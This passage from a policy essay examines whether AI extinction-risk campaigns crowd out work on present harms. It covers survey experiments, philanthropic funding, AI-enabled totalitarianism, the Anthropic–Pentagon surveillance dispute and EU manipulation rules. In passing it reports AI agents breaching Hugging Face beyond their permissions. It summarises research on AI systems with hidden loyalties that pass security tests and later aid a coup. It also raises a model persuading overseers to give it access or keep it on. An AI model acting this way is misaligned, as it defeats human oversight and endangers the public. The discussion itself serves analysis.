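The exception is the −0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction argument predicts. After the correction, the result narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce it, but that study had no British participants, so it could not have confirmed an effect that existed only in Britain. There is no particular reason to expect an effect only in Britain, and a drop of less than half a point on a ten-point scale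 would be small anyway.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The word "automatically" is important because a rating scale does not limit total worry, so someone can give ten out of ten to extinction, bias and job losses alike. The experiments therefore show that alarm about one danger does not make another seem less serious, but they do not show which danger people would spend an evening campaigning against.

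The experiments also took place in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face attack, when headlines about AI escaping human control were forecasts that readers could discount. Similar headlines today may report actual events, and nobody has repeated the experiments with headlines of that kind.

The article does not estimate the opposite effect either, whether reading about present harms lowers concern about extinction, although its design included a group that would have made this possible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer worried about existential risk, treats the result as obvious, since learning about a new danger of something rarely makes its other dangers less frightening. One reader replied that the finding might not hold in reverse and wanted to see research on it, worrying that people who think of a present harm as "the real problem"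 would draw funding and talent away from work on controlling advanced AI.

### When people have to choose

Another method deliberately makes attention scarce. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

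Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least persuasive. Respondents therefore saw each message a little over three times on average, alongside different messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, turns the choices into a score for each message. Respondents can't rate every message as important, as they could on a rating scale.

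Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second. Scores for the messages about children also varied least, which suggests that the theme appealed to people whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last overall. It did a little better among 18-to-24-year-olds, who ranked it fourth of six.

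This result gives little support to use bans, even though it looks like a victory for present harms. None of the six themes was surveillance, social scoring or predictive policing, so the test cannot show whether these would have done better than extinction. The winning theme, jobs, is not the main concern of either agenda. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the subject to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Weapons of mass destruction, the subject of a classic catastrophic-risk red line, did better than inequality, which is closer to the concerns of rights advocates. The difference between concrete and abstract dangers therefore explains the results better than the difference between the two agendas.

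A ranking of messages also doesn't show crowding out, because people may prefer a message about children even if an extinction message takes nothing away from it.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a public movement that starts with everyday concerns. They think extinction is a poor recruiting theme, and suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They say they have not tested these explanations on AI. A large survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, found that people in five countries ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment among important problems. Political attention to AI as a whole may therefore be scarce, and both camps may compete for it more with other subjects than with each other.

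Search data from Trippenbach and colleagues offers slight evidence that attention to a present harm can spill over to catastrophic risk. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter, the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the first AI safety summit. They rose in late August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit over it. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, which Trippenbach and colleagues consider a by-product of the first rise. But search volumes fluctuate with the news, as they point out, and looking something up takes far less effort than campaigning on it.

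Trippenbach and colleagues also propose a way for public anger to lead to protection against catastrophe. Parents would demand action on chatbots that encourage suicide, and legislators would respond with safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and whistleblower protections. Inspectors could later use the same powers to look for dangerous capabilities. They accept that the process might stop at age limits for chatbots. The Pro-Human Declaration's first result, Florida's cooperation on harm from AI companions, stopped at roughly that point.

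### After the alarm of spring 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023 provide a natural test outside the laboratory. If warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from present harms, interest in those harms and in the people who study them should have fallen after they were published.

The extinction warnings of spring 2023 mostly did not draw attention away from AI's present harms. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and Meredith Whittaker were higher after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings. Several critics of the warnings also gained Twitter followers faster than before. The publicity probably helped these critics, since reporters called them for the other side of the story.

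A simple statistical model of the searches finds small effects in both directions. When searches for existential risk from AI rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1 and for "copyright" by 0.3, though people look up copyright for many reasons besides AI. Most of the other effects could not be distinguished from zero. The model also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

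*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests that ChatGPT produced the interest and investment in AI, which then led more people to worry about extinction. This is simpler than the critics' explanation that talk of extinction produced hype and investment, which then distracted people from present harms. The paper accepts that warnings could cause some distraction if they concern only systems that do not exist yet and explicitly play down current harms. Campaigners can avoid such warnings, as the two large joint campaigns did.

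### Editors and legislators

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't detect crowding out in newsrooms or show how lawmakers react. Their participants read what the researchers gave them, whereas editors and committee chairs have a fixed number of slots for stories and hearings. An editor might rate bias as a serious problem, as the participants did, and still give the front page to a story about rogue AI. Lawmakers have to trade one bill against another, and they hear from lobbyists, party leaders and constituents as well as from headlines.

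*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news coverage of AI from around the world by the type of risk it described. Societal risks came first, legal and rights-related risks second, and existential risks fifth of six, ahead only of environmental ones. By that measure, editors had not let extinction risk push aside the concerns of rights advocates, although the study was published in January 2025 and so cannot cover the incidents of 2026.

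Coverage differs between outlets in ways the averages don't show. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the risks journalists emphasised varied by country and, in the United States, with the outlet's political orientation. A story about AI and catastrophe might therefore displace one about facial recognition in one newspaper but not in another that would not have run the facial recognition story anyway.

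Evidence on legislators is thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review considers Hoes and Gilardi's result a reason to doubt that individuals are distracted, but leaves open whether institutions are distracted in their agendas, funding, expertise or regulatory attention.

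The distraction argument has reached Parliament in Britain. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* records that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee thought catastrophic risks less likely but impossible to rule out. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as near-term security risks, but not police cameras. Legislators who turn away from extinction risk may turn to other security risks rather than to limits on the state.

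### What the funders spend

Funding is better documented than attention, but the records aren't all measured the same way. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The figures in the table come from the funders themselves.

| Funder | Amount | What the figure counts |
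|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) |
| Future of Life Institute | About $17 million in 2024 | All spending, including staff, media and grants |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from 2025 | A pledge by ten foundations covering several subjects |
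| Humanity AI's pooled fund | Over $18 million announced in 2026 | $8 million in grants and a $10 million open call |

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Some of these commitments cover several years, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, so the 2026 total overstates what grantees will spend that year.

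The Future of Life Institute is much smaller. Its finances page lists grants as 49 percent of its 2024 spending. *2024 FLI Audited Financials* puts those grants at $7.3 million, somewhat less than that share implies, and down from $9.2 million in 2023. Donations rose from $4.9 million in 2023 to $21.1 million in 2024. In 2025 the institute did little fundraising and covered the gap from funds that it treats as an endowment. Part of that endowment came from a large gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Spending from that gift does not take current donations away from other organisations.

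On the other side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched Humanity AI in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists the initiative's subjects as democracy, education, culture, work and security, so only part of the money will go to what campaigners for use bans would call rights advocacy. The foundations can also meet the pledge through their own grants, some of which they might have made anyway.

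Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first pooled grants. The AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Gebru's institute, DAIR, are among the organisations that received $500,000 each. Data & Society leads a $3 million project to give communities a say over AI. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 320 times the size of DAIR's.

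A gap that wide explains much of the resentment, but it doesn't show that the larger field took money from the smaller one. The totals also don't show how much either side spends on trying to win prohibitions. Coefficient Giving's figures mainly cover research, computing and training. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, describes one funder with a clear interest in restrictions, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its backer, Jaan Tallinn, lists data-centre certification, speed limits on AI and off-switches among his priorities. The bulletin estimates that the fund will give about $30 million in 2026, slightly less than in 2025.

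### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hypothetical foundation has $10 million a year for work on AI, and gives $6 million to rights groups and $4 million to groups working on catastrophic risk. Then a frightening incident creates widespread demand for action on rogue AI.

If the budget is fixed, the trustees can respond only by moving money, say $2 million. Alternatively, the foundation could change nothing while the incident brings in a new donor, who gives $8 million to catastrophic-risk groups and $2 million to rights groups.

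| | Rights groups | Catastrophic-risk groups | Rights groups' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | $6 million | $4 million | 60% |
| After, with a fixed budget | $4 million | $6 million | 40% |
| After, with a new donor | $8 million | $12 million | 40% |

The rights groups' share falls to 40 percent in both cases, but their income falls by a third if the budget is fixed and rises by a third if a new donor adds money. Judging by funding shares alone, both cases would look like crowding out, although it happens only when the budget is fixed.

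More money can still leave the rights groups worse off if specialists are scarce. Suppose that only 50 people can do this kind of work and that each costs $200,000 a year at first. The rights groups employ 30 of them and the catastrophic-risk groups 20, which uses up the original $10 million. If funding rises to $20 million and is all spent on the same 50 people, the cost of each doubles to $400,000. The rights groups' income has risen by a third, from $6 million to $8 million, but it now pays for 20 specialists instead of 30.

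Real labour markets are more flexible than this. A biologist who tests models for help with pathogens would probably never have worked on discrimination in welfare systems, and high salaries attract newcomers over time. But some staff, such as machine-learning researchers, auditors and people who know how to get a bill through a legislature, could work for either side. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its grantees to pay more to compete for talented people. It also says that staff time is the main limit on its own work, and that the field has more promising projects than people to carry them out. On that evidence, people are scarcer than money, at least on the catastrophic-risk side.

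### Would the money have gone to the other side?

One field can crowd out the other in philanthropy only if the same donors are choosing between them, and the donor lists suggest that few are. None of the ten foundations that launched Humanity AI appears among the eleven funders in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin may omit a foundation that makes an occasional safety grant, and its 2026 figures are guesses, but a large funder of both fields would be hard to overlook.

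The funders' other interests also differ widely. Coefficient Giving is expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare alongside AI. If it didn't fund work on AI risk, it would more likely have spent the money on those causes than on a campaign against facial recognition. The Humanity AI foundations have long supported the arts, workers, education and democracy. Without AI, Mellon would probably have spent its money on the humanities, and Lumina on colleges.

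Both fields have also grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023, months after the extinction warnings, it gave $1.1 million over two. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.3 million over three. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects, and Humanity AI pledged a larger sum two years later. There is no sign of a donor who left one field for the other, though these sums might have been bigger without the competition. The Ford Foundation cites surveys in which half of American adults say that AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. General unease about AI helps both fields raise money.

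The two agendas more plausibly compete for donors who have not yet chosen what to fund. Coefficient Giving is preparing for "a potential wave of new philanthropic funding", and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed for donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. According to the bulletin, Longview Philanthropy, which designs giving strategies for rich people, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct $350 million in 2026. A new donor who asks Longview for advice on AI is unlikely to end up paying for a lawsuit about police cameras. Humanity AI is also looking for more funders. Whoever reaches an undecided donor first may shape that person's giving for years, so here one side's gain could be the other's loss.

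Some of the new money would not exist without the AI boom. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, and the bulletin's forecast is that it will give about $250 million in 2026. Rights advocates who accuse AI companies of buying influence would probably refuse this money, so it is unlikely to have been diverted from them. The foundation's programme also covers AI's effect on young people, so some of the money will go towards addressing a present harm.

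### Access to officials

A separate complaint is that money can buy access. According to Bristow and colleagues, rights advocates believe the catastrophic-risk camp is better organised, recruits students more effectively, places sympathetic people in influential posts and gets governments to frame their policies in its terms. Critics also accuse some political advisers in that camp of conflicts of interest. Catastrophic-risk advocates dispute the claimed imbalance.

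A foundation can affect policy by funding a fellowship that places a specialist in a legislator's office or a ministry for a year. The office gains an expert it could not have afforded, so it can deal with more subjects. The expert also helps choose which briefings the legislator reads and which of a limited number of witnesses a committee hears. An expert who has spent years worrying about pandemics will think first of people who share that worry. A single fellow can therefore increase the time an office has for AI and direct more of that time to one of the two agendas.

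A researcher could find out which effect is larger by comparing the bills and hearings of offices that hosted funded specialists with those of similar offices that did not, before and after the specialists arrived. The question is becoming more pressing because Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its work on AI policy in Washington, and the bulletin reports that it is recruiting more people for policy jobs there.

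The clearest case of possible crowding out is the first AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes how existential risk had by then come up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, such as misuse and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

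Before the Bletchley summit, the British government said that it did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, and that existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. This is partly right, since a country can ban its own police from using facial recognition without other countries' agreement. But a rights group that wanted an international rule would have had little opportunity to press for one at the summit.

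American policy at the time is evidence against one agenda crowding out the other. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction diverted legislators' attention, called the order comprehensive. In Congress, members of both parties introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy.

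The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, changed his mind partly because of this record. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes his admission that he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He distinguishes distraction among individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi tested, from distraction among the coalitions that lobby governments, and thinks neither has happened. He thinks the two coalitions have often benefited from each other since the executive order, though they have generally refused to work together. He is one observer, but he had publicly argued the opposite and had little to gain by retracting it.

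The same blog post makes the opposite accusation, that the ethics camp's concerns have turned the Trump administration and many members of Congress against the word "safety". It claims they will not listen to warnings about extinction until someone explains how these differ from the ethics camp's concerns. If this is right, officials turn down meetings because they associate the visitor with people they dislike, not because they lack time. The claim rests on the writer's impressions from 2025. In 2026 the White House hosted the signing of voluntary safety standards, so the word no longer puts off everyone there.

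However, President Trump signed those standards with company leaders, not with either camp. Companies with hundreds of federal lobbyists have far more influence in Washington than either camp does. If meetings with senior officials are scarce, industry is the most likely reason a rights advocate or a catastrophic-risk advocate fails to get one.

At the United Nations, member states have priority, and campaigners usually need an official or a friendly government to speak for them. When Volker Türk addressed the Human Rights Council in September 2026, he raised both causes but asked for red lines only on catastrophic risk.

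## Mass surveillance as a catastrophic risk in itself

Rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates would have much less to compete over if mass surveillance were itself a catastrophic risk. Some writers on existential risk think it is, because AI could let a dictatorship watch its subjects so closely that nobody could ever remove it. This lock-in would be an existential catastrophe even without mass deaths, since humanity would permanently lose its prospects. The claim goes further than Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, in which surveillance weakens a society before some other shock topples it. If the claim is right, a ban on using AI for such surveillance would also serve as a red line against catastrophic risk.

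### How a dictatorship could become permanent

Before modern AI existed, the economist Bryan Caplan considered whether a totalitarian world order could last in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford book on global catastrophic risks. In a preview of the chapter on the economics website Econlib (2005), he found some comfort in how short-lived the main totalitarian regimes had been. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives.

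According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, regimes like these ended because of external forces, internal resistance or value drift, in which later rulers no longer want what the founders wanted. AI surveillance mainly affects internal resistance, and the argument has four steps:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to watch the population and carry out orders. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants for some 16 million people.
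2. AI could do much of this work. Software could read everyone's messages and follow everyone's movements, while autonomous weapons took over from soldiers and riot police.
3. Coups, defections and revolts would become much harder. Plotters could not recruit each other unobserved, and there would be fewer officers and officials whose refusal mattered.
4. A regime that no longer faced these threats would have little internal reason to fall.

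East Germany's collapse suggests that a permanent dictatorship would have to automate enforcement as well as surveillance. The Stasi knew a great deal about the regime's opponents. But when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot, and a month later the border was open. Better surveillance might not have saved the government.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about obedience. It examines how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson and colleagues consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in established democracies. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI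 systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems with hidden loyalties, which would pass security tests and later take part in a coup. A few officials could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. The paper's summary contrasts this with the present, when even dictators rely on other people to stay in power.

Davidson and colleagues explain how a group could take power without much human help, and Caplan asks how long such a group could keep it. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, which is about half a percent per century if spread evenly. When he repeated the figure in a 2008 Econlib post, he admitted that it involved guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes AI, surveillance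 and autonomous weapons among the technologies that could make such a regime stable, but considers this outcome less likely than some other global catastrophes. So even people who take stable totalitarianism seriously don't usually treat it as the most probable disaster.

### Rivals, heirs and errors

A dictatorship that its own citizens cannot overthrow can still lose a war. Allied armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Nuclear weapons make invasion less likely, but a permanent dictatorship in one country would not be a catastrophe for all of humanity. That would require one regime to dominate the others, or all the major powers to become dictatorships. Exclusive access to superhuman weapons development could give one regime that dominance, but only if it got far ahead of everyone else.

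Succession is a harder problem for the argument. Both of Caplan's examples of a regime softening followed a leader's death. Surveillance helps an heir keep power, but it doesn't make him want what his predecessor wanted. AI systems might go on enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, but that is pure speculation for now. Still, a leader's death doesn't always soften a regime, as North Korea's two father-to-son successions since 1948 show.

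Surveillance software also makes mistakes. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 10,000 plotters, and its software classifies people correctly 99 times out of 100. It will flag 9,900 of the plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one in a hundred flagged people is a plotter. A police force bound by law could do little with that list. A dictatorship could harass everyone on it, but people have less reason to stay loyal if they get punished anyway. AI agents could cheaply shorten the list by investigating each person on it, provided they did not repeat the software's mistakes.

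A ruler who replaces his officers with AI has to trust the AI. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face acted outside their permissions, and a dictator would face the same problem with a police force of such agents. The lock-in argument therefore assumes that somebody has largely solved AI control, which is the problem that worries most catastrophic-risk advocates.

The evidence from existing digital repression supports a weaker claim, that surveillance helps autocrats stay in power. *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper by Martin Beraja and colleagues, found that Chinese local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protest. *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reported that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors used more digital repression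 on average. That may partly be because rich, well-organised states can afford surveillance and would have lasted anyway.

Neither finding comes close to showing that a regime could become permanent. Thirty-seven collapses among 91 regimes in eighteen years is a risk of about 3 percent a year. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need to cut that risk to about 0.07 percent, roughly a fortieth as much. Halving the 3 percent risk would extend the average dictatorship from about 35 years to 70, which would be terrible for the people living under it but not permanent. Automating the army as well might make a much larger difference, but no regime has done it, so there is no data on its effect.

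### The ban that would follow

The lock-in argument supports a different ban from those in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Article 5 restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. A ruler trying to entrench his power would care more about combining everything the state can find out about everyone, and he would probably give that job to an intelligence service. The Act does not apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

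A ban aimed at lock-in would limit governments' mass analysis of citizens, regardless of which agency does it or how that agency got the data. The table compares the two approaches.

| Practice | Article 5 | A limit on governments' mass analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Police match the face of everyone in a square, live | Banned, with exceptions | Banned |
| Police search recorded footage for one suspect | Not banned | Allowed with a warrant |
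| An intelligence service buys location data and profiles every citizen | Outside the Act | Banned |
| An employer uses software to read its workers' emotions | Banned | Not covered |

A ban on mass analysis would be difficult to word, because governments already analyse everyone's records for ordinary purposes, such as checking every tax return for fraud. Drafters could instead forbid agencies from merging their databases into profiles of individuals, or from inferring people's political views and associations, unless a judge has approved the investigation of a particular person.

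This argument supports only part of what rights advocates want. It gives no reason to forbid emotion recognition in a call centre or biased software in a welfare office, so a campaign that relied on it could leave those out. The ban would also have to come early, while courts can still enforce it. It could stop an elected government from building the means to stay in power, but a ruler who already controls the courts would ignore it. It would therefore do much more to prevent lock-in in democracies than in existing dictatorships.

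### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished a supplier for insisting on a limit much like this one. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

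The two exceptions correspond to surveillance and obedience in the lock-in argument, but Anthropic's reasons only partly match that argument. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he mainly argued that today's AI is too unreliable, and he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He came closer to the lock-in argument in a January 2026 essay calling for red lines against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", including in democracies.

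The department objected to a company having control over military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, dismissed the surveillance story as fake and said that no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions, Common Dreams reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Anthropic replied that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that he would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

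If Michael's account is right, his objection was fair, because a private company should not rule on such requests during a military operation. A limit written by Congress would avoid that problem. The two sides also disagreed about how much protection a promise to obey the law gives. If buying and analysing citizens' data is lawful, "all lawful uses" includes it, and a department that has no plans for mass surveillance loses little by ruling it out.

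Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying the two sides were "very close".

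Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, though she said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable judgment that a risk existed, not malice. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control, as a problem with the commercial version of Claude that Anthropic had helped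 fix.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. That day, Michael repeated on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). His list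 was broader than the two exceptions in the court record.

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or autonomous warfare was the "impetus" for the designation. But the cases were about free speech, fair procedure and the government's power to exclude suppliers, so whoever finally wins, they will not give Americans a surveillance ban.

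Anthropic's limit was a weak ban. It was a contract term, and the company could neither see what the department typed into Claude nor block a forbidden use. By 1 May the department had also agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's report to Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which makes it harder for one company to plant a hidden loyalty. But when a government has several providers, one company's refusal does not stop it. Davidson and colleagues also recommend principles for governments' own use of advanced AI, which could include a legal limit on mass analysis.

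The case did bring people from both camps to the same side. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil-liberties organisations, filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, and EFF joined another. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one, as did the American Federation of Teachers, which had signed the Pro-Human Declaration. These supporters may not have agreed on much beyond the case. EFF's partners included the libertarian Cato Institute, which may have cared more about free speech than about surveillance. Still, rights groups filed briefs supporting an AI company whose chief executive had warned of totalitarianism. They would have been less likely to do the same for a rule on self-replicating models.

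### Surveillance as a way to prevent catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that preventing catastrophe could also require more surveillance. He asks what would happen if a new invention let almost anyone destroy a city. Someone would eventually do it, so civilisation could survive only if governments could stop every attempt in advance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom presents this as something survival might require in such a world, and he acknowledges that a tyrant could misuse it.

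Caplan warned in 2008 that people who turned to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily bring about totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. Advocates of reducing catastrophic risk who want both a surveillance ban and a treaty on frontier AI therefore have to show that inspectors can enforce the treaty without mass surveillance.

For now they probably can. Bostrom's argument concerns dangers that an individual could create almost anywhere, but training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could do much of the work without collecting information about private individuals:

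| Check | Who or what it exposes |
|---|---|
| Registering AI chips as factories ship them | Machines and the firms that own them |
| Measuring how much power and computing a data centre uses | Machines |
| Testing a model before release | The model |
| Reading training code and data | Company secrets, and any personal data in the training set |
| Interviewing AI researchers and tracking their employment | A small profession |
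| Scanning conversations for requests about weapons | Everyone who uses the product |
| Monitoring home computers | Nearly everyone |

Rights advocates would have little reason to oppose the first three. Researchers have more reason to object, because the interviews and employment checks in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would restrict their work and perhaps their speech.

AI companies already scan conversations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The government version can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. The company may therefore monitor someone who asks Claude about pathogens at home more closely than an agency that uses it to profile citizens. A red line against AI help with weapons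 would make this kind of scanning more common, because testers can't find every way around a model's refusals before release. Legislators could limit the loss of privacy by restricting what companies may scan for, how long they keep the results and who else can see them.

Checks on machines may not be enough for long. As training requires fewer chips, the treaty's 16-chip limit for unmonitored clusters would have to shrink, and at the rate Scher and colleagues expect, it would reach a single chip in about two and a half years. Inspectors would then need to know about equipment in ordinary offices and university departments. The treaty's research restrictions would slow the limit's decline, but enforcing them means watching researchers more closely.

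## Bans on manipulation and concern about superhuman persuasion

Rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates both name manipulation as a danger. It stayed on the Global Call's list when mass surveillance dropped off, and both Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and the safety rules for frontier AI mention it. Manipulation seems the most likely subject for a single prohibition that could serve both agendas. But Article 5 depends on how an AI system influences someone and what harm follows, while the frontier rules depend on how strongly a model can influence people.

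### What the EU's ban requires

An AI system breaks the manipulation clause of Article 5 only if all of these are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
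4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's original draft banned only subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Without that change the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, whose users can read every word. The Future of Privacy Forum also explains that a company can breach the ban without intending to manipulate anyone, so a firm that trained its chatbot only to keep people talking could not defend itself by saying it never meant to mislead them.

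The condition about harm is harder to meet. The main examples of harm in the Act's preamble are serious effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests. The neighbouring clause on exploiting vulnerabilities does not mention loneliness, so it may not protect a lonely user who has no other vulnerability.

Ordinary persuasion, such as personalised advertising, remains legal as long as companies avoid the forbidden techniques (Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). EU media law already banned subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory points out.

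The ban is also deliberately limited. It is subject to the Act's national security exception, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes, and does not cover research, development or laboratory testing before a company releases a system, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

### What superhuman persuasion would mean

People campaigning against catastrophic AI risk worry about a model that persuades better than any human. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a government or a would-be dictator, could win elections and silence opposition without breaking any law on manipulation. A model with goals of its own might also persuade its overseers to give it more access or leave it switched on.

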